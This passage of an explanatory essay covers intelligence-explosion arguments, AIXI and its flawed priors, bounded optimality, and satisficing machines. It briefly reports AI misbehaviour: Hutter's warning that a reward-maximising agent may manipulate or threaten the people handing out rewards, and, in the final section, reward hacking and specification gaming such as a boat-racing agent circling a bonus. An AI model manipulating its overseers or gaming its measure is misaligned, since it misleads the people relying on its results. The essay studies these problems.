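When c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice as big grows about four times as fast. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date. If R is 0.1, enough to buy the equivalent of the human community in ten years at the starting price, that date comes after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it comes after about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the spending, after a little over 21.

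Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to become ten times as large, and only about one more year to become 100 times as large. By then a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, and prices have to be halving every two weeks. The chips still have to be manufactured, however fast the designers think, and the equations allow no time for this.

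Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations are no longer valid. Prices had kept falling only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold.

He estimated that hardware equal to 10,000 human brains cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, the infinity point would come in about 2036. But machines also needed a general theory of problem-solving, which he thought could take anything from one year to fifty. According to notes added to an online copy of the essay, his stages together give a date between 2022 and 2076.

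### Vinge's singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. John von Neumann applied it to technological progress in a conversation that a colleague reported in 1958. Vernor Vinge tied it to superhuman intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought rapid progress without superhuman minds would produce only "a glut of technical riches".

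Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

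He also described how the forecast could fail. If a single neuron did much more computing than most people supposed, the machines of 1992 might have ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the design work needed to take it further. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement. On this account, the runaway happens only if machines take over the design of machines before people run out of ways to improve them.

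Vinge thought people working with computers was probably an easier route than AI alone. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. This fits Simon's guess that people and computers would each be strong where the other was weak.

### Kurzweil and merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, and he based his predicted dates on the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed the acceleration to feedback, in which people use each generation of tools to make the next and success attracts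 more money.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that machines would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. By then, he wrote, people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He put all human thought at about 10²⁶ computations per second, or ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.

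| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computations per second added per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human thought | equal | a billion times as much |

For the first row to hold, speed per dollar would have to double about every six months between the two dates. The group also points out that Kurzweil never explains why a billion is the right multiple. If machines as powerful as the whole human race arrive every year from the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the great disruption should wait until the mid-2040s. The table also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepted that software mattered even more, and expected it to come from studying the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after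 the data. The neural networks that have since succeeded owe little to brain scans. Kurzweil has hardly changed his forecast, and according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, his later book puts the singularity in the 2040s.

In Kurzweil's singularity, knowledge grows extremely fast but remains finite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book, he notes that if knowledge W grows at the rate Wᵃ, where the exponent a is greater than 1, it becomes infinite at a definite date. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and preferred a formula in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, which gives a finite value for every date.

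### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument in 2010. He defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
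3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

These premises imply that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he gave little weight to forecasts based on hardware. His timetable looks cautious after the mathematical results of 2026.

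He gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning should qualify, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a brain does not qualify by itself, because a more accurate copy of a person's brain is no more intelligent than the person.

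All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. The prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 would be a defeater, and so would an AI+ that saw no advantage in building its own replacement. When Chalmers raised the matter at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

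He also allowed that self-improvement might be narrow. A system could keep getting better at writing programs that write programs without getting any better at settling political disputes. The explosion matters only if the self-improving ability also improves other abilities that people care about, or at least the ability to build systems that have them.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, a machine that is more intelligent than another by some percentage is also better at designing intelligent machines by a similar percentage. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that began the series.

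Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series of machines in which the first gain in intelligence is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than the first. Machines could therefore pass the human level and go on improving for ever without getting far beyond it. Showing that machines can surpass people doesn't establish that their intelligence can grow without limit. That conclusion requires the further premise that the gains don't shrink too fast.

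Intelligence can also grow without a ceiling while the gains shrink. If the gain in each generation is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

Chalmers agreed that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that small differences in ability can have very large effects, as when Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is weak support, since Turing and the average person faced the same problem, whereas returns might diminish because each generation of machines faces a harder one. Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis.

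### Speed and intelligence

A machine could also improve by running faster. Chalmers traces this argument to Solomonoff's essay and to a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs, the first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take

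2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Chalmers supposes that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent, so that speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. He adds that physical laws would make this impossible long before then. By the time intelligence has risen a hundredfold in this example, speed has risen by a factor of more than 500 trillion. The latest machine took about a fifth of a microsecond to design and build, during which light travels less than 70 metres.

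Thinking faster does not necessarily make a mind more intelligent. Vinge called a human-level mind running on a faster clock "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a thousand years of fast thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers speeding up a simulated world together with everyone in it. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only one inhabitant thinks faster, she can reflect more on each observation, but she observes less for every hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information. Simon's house-seller, for instance, would not get more offers by thinking faster.

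Intelligence may also have a maximum. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a more intelligent player can do no better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but players can only get closer to it. Hutter had earlier defined a perfect agent for all computable environments, which would set an upper limit on intelligence. He did not think people were close to that limit, but said he couldn't rule it out.

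### The exponent

A single equation covers most of these cases:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

I is the intelligence of the best machines, where 1 is the human level, and c sets how fast they improve at the start. The exponent k describes how progress depends on the intelligence already reached. If k is 1, machines that are twice as intelligent improve twice as fast, so the percentage gain each year stays the same. If k is 0.5, they improve only 1.4 times as fast, and the percentage gain falls. If k is 2, they improve four times as fast, and the percentage gain doubles.

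Every row of the table starts from I = 1 with c set at 0.1 a year, so progress begins at 10 per cent a year.

| k | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 12 | 612 years |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 148 | 69 years |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 1,024 | just under 50 years |
| 2 | 1.11 | infinite | – | 9.99 years |

With k at 0.5, I has no ceiling and machines are well beyond the human level after ten years, but there is no explosion, because growth slows to 1 per cent a year by the time I reaches 100. With k at 1, I grows fast, at a steady exponential rate, but never becomes infinite. With k above 1, I becomes infinite 1/(c(k − 1)) years from the start, which is 100 years if k is 1.1 and ten years if k is 2. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so in practice k would have to fall at some point. But if k stayed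 near 2 for nine years, I would have reached 10 and would be doubling in six months.

Superhuman AI is therefore possible with any of these exponents, but a mathematical singularity requires k above 1. Changing c changes only the timing. Good's argument is compatible with every row because he established only that machines keep improving. Chalmers's constant 10 per cent per generation gives k = 1 if every generation takes equally long to build. If doubling a machine's intelligence also halves the time it needs to build its successor, the same 10 per cent gives k = 2.

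The value of k also depends on how people measure intelligence. Hutter imagines a chess program whose strength rises by the same amount every day from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. On this scale k is 0. If an observer instead scores the program as 1 divided by its distance from perfection, a strength of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. On that scale k is 2, even though the program plays the same games. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess. Intelligence in general has no agreed scale, and Chalmers accepts that his own argument works on some measures and fails on others.

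None of these writers measured k, and Turing, Good and Vinge wrote down no equation. Solomonoff derived c² by assuming, without offering data, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the percentage rate at which prices fall. Kurzweil had data on 49 machines, but human engineers built them while the engineers' numbers and budgets were growing, so his chart doesn't separate the effect of better tools from that of more people and money. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) calls the growth assumptions behind such arguments scientifically implausible, and researchers have since tried to measure the returns to AI research directly. The start of an explosion would reveal little about k, because after one year the machines in the table's first and last rows differ by less than 1 per cent.

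## Mathematical models of an agent without limits and of the best limited agent, 1964 to 2026

A growth equation for intelligence needs a way to measure intelligence, which the early writers on the singularity did not have. Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2000 by describing AIXI, an agent with no limit on computation that plans perfectly from whatever information it has. He built AIXI on a prediction method that Solomonoff had published in 1964, two decades before Solomonoff's equations about the price of computing.

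### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose somebody sees the bits 01010101 and has to guess the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output begins with those bits. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count for more, but long ones still count. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print 0 next.

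The lengths below are invented, since real ones depend on the programming language.

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 for ever | 10 bits | 8 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then only 0s | 13 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then only 1s | 13 bits | 1 | 1 |

If these were the only programs short enough to matter, the next bit would be 0 with probability 9/10. Once a 0 appears, the last program drops out, and the first program's share of the weight rises from 8/10 to 8/9.

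The method learns quickly. If some program of K bits generates the sequence, a forecaster who always picks the bit with more weight makes at most K mistakes. In Solomonoff's set-up, the weights add up to at most 1. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so n mistakes leave at most 2^(−n). The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so n can't exceed K.

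Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this covers the digits of π, because a short program prints them. After seeing the first few digits, the method would predict the rest with high probability. Savage's bettor, who had to guess a remote digit, was uncertain only because finding it takes a lot of computation. Simon made the same point about chess in 1972, when he wrote that a player's uncertainty is "introduced into a perfectly certain environment" by an inability to compute (quoted in Lee, 2022, *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*).

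### AIXI

A forecaster only watches, while an agent's actions change what it sees next. Hutter divides the agent's life into cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible by the last cycle, m. An environment is a program q that takes in actions and gives out percepts. AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

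aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right:

- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all the environment programs that fit. A program fits if it would answer the agent's actions, past and planned, with exactly the percepts received so far and those imagined for the future.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in that imagined future.
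- Each Σ(x) adds up the results over every percept that might come in that cycle.
- Each max(a) assumes that the agent will take the best action in that later cycle, given what it has seen by then.
- argmax(aₖ) picks the present action with the highest total.

This is the umbrella-carrier's rule of maximising expected value, except that the possible states of the world are all computable environments and their probabilities are Solomonoff's weights.

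For example, suppose AIXI has one pull left on a machine with two levers, and two programs fit everything it has seen so far. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 1/5 × 10 = 2 for the right. AIXI pulls the right lever, although it will probably get nothing. With several pulls left, the formula also counts the benefit of finding out early which program is true.

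AIXI can still lack knowledge. Hutter remarks that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. In one of his examples, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. If the agent doesn't know which action leads where, more computing can't help. In another, a robot works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good, so a robot that starts with no knowledge has no time to learn to recharge. Animals survive such dangers through reflexes and a protected childhood. So Simon's second source of difficulty, the uncertainty of the world outside the organism, remains even for an agent with unlimited computing.

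AIXI is also designed only to maximize reward. Hutter warned in the same paper that if people hand out the rewards, a sufficiently intelligent agent may get more reward by manipulating or threatening them. He thought this would be true of any successful AI.

### Why no computer can run it

To calculate the weights in the formula, a computer must determine which programs produce the right percepts. Some produce them only after a very long time, and others run forever without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, in every case, whether another program will ever stop. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that ran the tester on its own code and then did the opposite of what the tester predicted, so the tester would be wrong about that program.

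A computer can approach the true weights from below by running more programs for longer, but no computer, however fast, can calculate how much weight is still missing.

Hutter therefore designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, and works as follows:

1. Generate every possible proof up to a certain length, and keep each program for which there is a proof that it never overstates the reward it can expect.
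2. In every cycle, run all the remaining programs. Each one proposes an action and states an expected reward.
3. Take the action with the highest stated reward.

Judged by stated rewards, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose reward estimates have a short enough proof. A program that acts well but lacks such a proof may still beat it. Hutter compared the idea to monkeys at typewriters, and it resembles the British Museum algorithm that Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected in the 1950s.

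There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters of text, and t is a million. One action takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Each additional bit doubles the time. The search for proofs happens only once but takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

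Hutter accepted that AIXItl was usable for toy problems at best. He valued AIXI as a definition of intelligence from which people could derive more practical systems, just as a formal theory can be useful even if nobody can compute its predictions exactly.

### A perfect agent with bad assumptions

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so choosing a different computer changes all of Solomonoff's weights. AIXI starts with these weights as its prior probabilities. The choice does little harm in prediction because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program. Switching computers therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

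Hutter had expected AIXI to be about as robust, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is not. Their most striking example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any routine that a computer could follow, however foolish. This prior gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

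If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing world has 10/11 of the weight, departing from the routine can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will keep to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. Experience won't change this, because the punishing world looks like an ordinary one to an agent that never disobeys. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, AIXI could be stuck with a routine that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

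Under another prior, an AIXI with a fixed lifetime assigns every action the same value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

These results also affect the measurement of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. This score would give the growth equations a scale for intelligence. But Leike and Hutter showed that one choice of computer brings AIXI's score close to zero, and that another brings the score for doing nothing close to the maximum. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

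Leike and Hutter regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural, so the results don't show that a sensible prior would go wrong. It is hard to say what makes a prior sensible. They describe a failed attempt from 2010 to define a natural computer mathematically.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But one of the exploring agents that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It could even meet their standard by falling into a trap, since an agent that can't get out soon learns to do as well as it can there.

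So even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee good choices. An agent also needs suitable starting assumptions, or a safe way to discover that its assumptions are wrong.

### Problems that stay hard

No program can determine in every case whether another program will halt. Other problems can be solved but take too long. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer 1,000 times as fast can increase n by only about ten in the same time.

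Chess on an ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the best move in each. To study how the difficulty grows, mathematicians extend chess to an n-by-n board with more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any algorithm for finding perfect play in this game needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. They left out the rule that makes a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Their proof concerns perfect play in the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it places no limit on how well a program such as AlphaZero can play ordinary chess.

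Many other supposed limits rest on conjectures. The 3-SAT problem has n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "p is true, or q is true, or r is false". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition, if any exist. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from around 2000, is that every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

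In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude had found the core of an algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic published its own refutation as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 statements, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

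But 2¹⁰⁰ is still about 10³⁰. The refutation leaves open whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and 2^√n eventually outgrows every such power. The theorem about chess also stands, because its proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but any claimed limit on machines that depends on the hypothesis now needs another argument.

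Physics sets limits too, but Hutter argued in 2012 that computers were still so far from these limits that they could change enormously before the limits mattered.

### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

Some researchers have tried to prove that complexity rules out human-level AI. The best-known attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data pairing situations with what people did in them. She may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately noticeably more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that this is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take far too long.

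Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard. Somebody receives samples of data and is promised that either a short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle by running her method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since the puzzle is hard, the argument goes, no such method exists.

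Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The argument works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could generate quickly, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. But she only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

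Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a collection used to test image recognition. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same proof would also imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

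This seems to me a decisive objection to the proof, though not a demonstration that human-level AI is learnable.

 

Guerzhoy makes no such claim either. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases built into particular learning methods. Neural networks for images, for example, succeed where a blind search would fail because their design suits images. A built-in bias can therefore help a learner, although it can also trap one, as the dogmatic prior traps AIXI. Even a sound proof would depend on the unproved assumption that problems like the puzzle have no fast solution.

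*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human-level AI is impossible for a different reason, which is that mathematics cannot adequately model systems like the human mind. But a machine can match people's results without modeling how people get them. AlphaZero, for example, plays better chess than any grandmaster without a model of a grandmaster's brain.

### The best program for a given machine

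The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they compare four kinds of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the best action, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

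A metalevel rational agent chooses the best course of thinking for each decision, taking into account the time and computation that thinking takes. Good proposed this in 1971 as "type II rationality". But finding the best way to think about a decision can be harder than making the decision, which is the same regress Conlisk described.

The fourth kind, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs instead of single decisions:

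best program = argmax(l) V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, l is any program that M can run, and E is the environment, or a range of possible environments with probabilities. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E, including any harm caused by the program being slow. In tournament chess, for example, V reflects games lost on time.

A machine with finite memory always has a best program, because it can hold only finitely many. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, which can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them would score best in tournaments against human grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

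This definition stops the regress for the agent, which only has to run its program. The hard work of finding a good program falls to whatever designs it. Natural selection did that work for the forager whose senses are as sharp as its metabolism can support, and training does some of it for neural networks, but neither guarantees the best result. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, consider bounded optimality the best available framework but accept that it is often difficult to attain.

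Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for some simple machines. One of these sorts letters and must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses:

| Rule | Time needed | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always comes after exactly 7 seconds, the machine should use rule C. But if the letter is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, rule C finishes in time only three times in ten and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while rule B finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. The best program therefore depends on the environment as well as the machine. In simulations with irregular arrivals, Russell and Subramanian found that a well-chosen sequence of rules could do about 7 per cent better than the best single rule on the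 same hardware.

### When to stop thinking

Further computation is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the value lost to delay, so a calculation that can't change the decision is worth nothing. Suppose an agent's best option so far is worth 0.6, and another second of thought has a one-in-five chance of turning up an option worth 0.9. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If a second's delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1, the agent should act now. If it reduces the value by 0.02, the agent should keep thinking.

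When waiting has a fixed cost per second, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the one with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. Take a machine whose answer has quality 1 − e^(−t) after t seconds. The quality starts at 0, reaches 0.63 after one second and 0.95 after three, and never quite gets to 1. If each second of waiting costs 0.1,

net value = 1 − e^(−t) − 0.1t.

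At time t the answer improves at a rate of e^(−t) per second. The machine should stop when that rate falls to 0.1, at t = ln 10, or 2.30 seconds. The answer then has quality 0.90, waiting has subtracted 0.23, and the net value is 0.67.

A machine ten times as fast reaches quality 1 − e^(−10t) after t seconds. The same calculation gives a stopping time of 0.46 seconds and a net value of 0.94.

| Speed | Best time to stop | Quality | Net value |
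|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at once | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.30 seconds | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.46 seconds | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.07 seconds | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The machine with speed 10 does twice as much computing as the original in a fifth of the time. It still has to stop, because its net value would fall from 0.94 to 0.77 if it ran for 2.30 seconds, as the original does. After ten seconds of waiting, no net value is left, however fast the machine is.

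Extra speed also adds less as the machine gets faster, because no answer can be worth more than 1. The first tenfold increase from the original machine adds 0.27, and the next adds 0.05. Raising the maximum would require better information or better options, such as more buyers for Simon's house-seller.

The worked example fits what Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, calls "flexibly-bounded rationality", in which technology moves the bounds without removing them. Marwala also argues that all models are wrong and that a decision based on a wrong model can't be rational. This standard is too high, because an agent can make the best possible use of an imperfect model.

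### Who knows what thinking costs?

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply the same reasoning to people. They propose that psychologists explain a mental habit by asking which of the methods a brain could run gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the effort of using it. They call such a method resource-rational. A habit that looks like a mistake may be a sensible way to save effort.

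One such habit is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they think of. If people adjust that number until further adjustment isn't worth the effort, they should adjust it less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this in 2018 by setting both penalties, and the participants behaved as predicted.

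Simon had doubted that a chooser usually knows the costs of searching and thinking. The experiment avoids the circular reasoning of economists who infer those costs from the choice, but it doesn't fully resolve Simon's doubt, because people seldom face a stated price per second in everyday life.

The doubt matters little if the machine's estimate of the loss from waiting is roughly right, as with the house-seller's acceptance price. In the worked case, the true loss is 0.1 a second, and a machine that knows this gets a net value of 0.67. One that estimates the loss at 0.05 stops after 3.00 seconds and gets 0.65, and one that estimates it at 0.2 stops after 1.61 seconds and gets 0.64. But a machine that overestimates the loss tenfold answers at once and gets nothing.

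Misjudging the problem's difficulty can be just as bad. If the question is ten times as hard as estimated, the quality after t seconds is only 1 − e^(−t/10). A machine that still stops after 2.30 seconds ends up with a net value of −0.02, slightly worse than if it had done no computation.

Russell and Subramanian offer a partial solution for a designer who doesn't know how much time a program will have. The program runs the best method for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose an ideal program would have acted at time t. The first run with a deadline of at least t has a deadline of less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. The doubling program therefore does at least as well as the ideal one if its machine is four times as fast.

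If an answer loses value at a steady rate as time passes and there is no deadline, the doubling program also needs a stopping rule. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, and it accepts the first answer that meets that level, which would be 0.90 in the worked case. The right level depends on how fast the answer loses value, so someone has to estimate that rate before the program starts.

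## Machines designed to stop at a good enough result, 2011 to 2026

Russell and Subramanian gave their program an aspiration level because waiting for a better answer carried a penalty. Other researchers want machines to stop at a good enough answer even when further search carries no penalty. Such a machine would be designed to fall short of bounded optimality, the best performance its hardware allows. These researchers argue that people can rarely write down exactly what they want. A machine therefore works from an imperfect measure of it, and a very thorough search tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong.

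In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes a program that learned to get its highest score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling around one bonus instead of finishing the race. In another example, simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast evolved large legs and then fell over. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

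### A flawed measure under pressure

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small numerical example in which a language model gives three kinds of answer. Each has a true quality and a superficial appeal, and the measured score is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal.

| Answer | How often it occurs | True quality | Appeal | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
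| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest score. The measure still looks sound in ordinary use, because it ranks A above B and C rarely occurs. If a program draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, it will return C whenever at least one C is drawn, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

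| Answers drawn | Chance of returning C | Average measured score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little search improves true quality, which peaks at four draws and then falls. The measured score keeps rising, so someone who sees only the score can't tell that quality is falling.

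A satisficer that takes the first answer scoring at least 0.6 does better than any of these. It returns A 96 per cent of the time, needs about two draws and averages 0.880 in true quality. But if its standard is 0.63, only C passes. As with Simon's aspiration levels, the result depends heavily on where the standard is set.

Real language models behave similarly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between measured and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the measure on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last.

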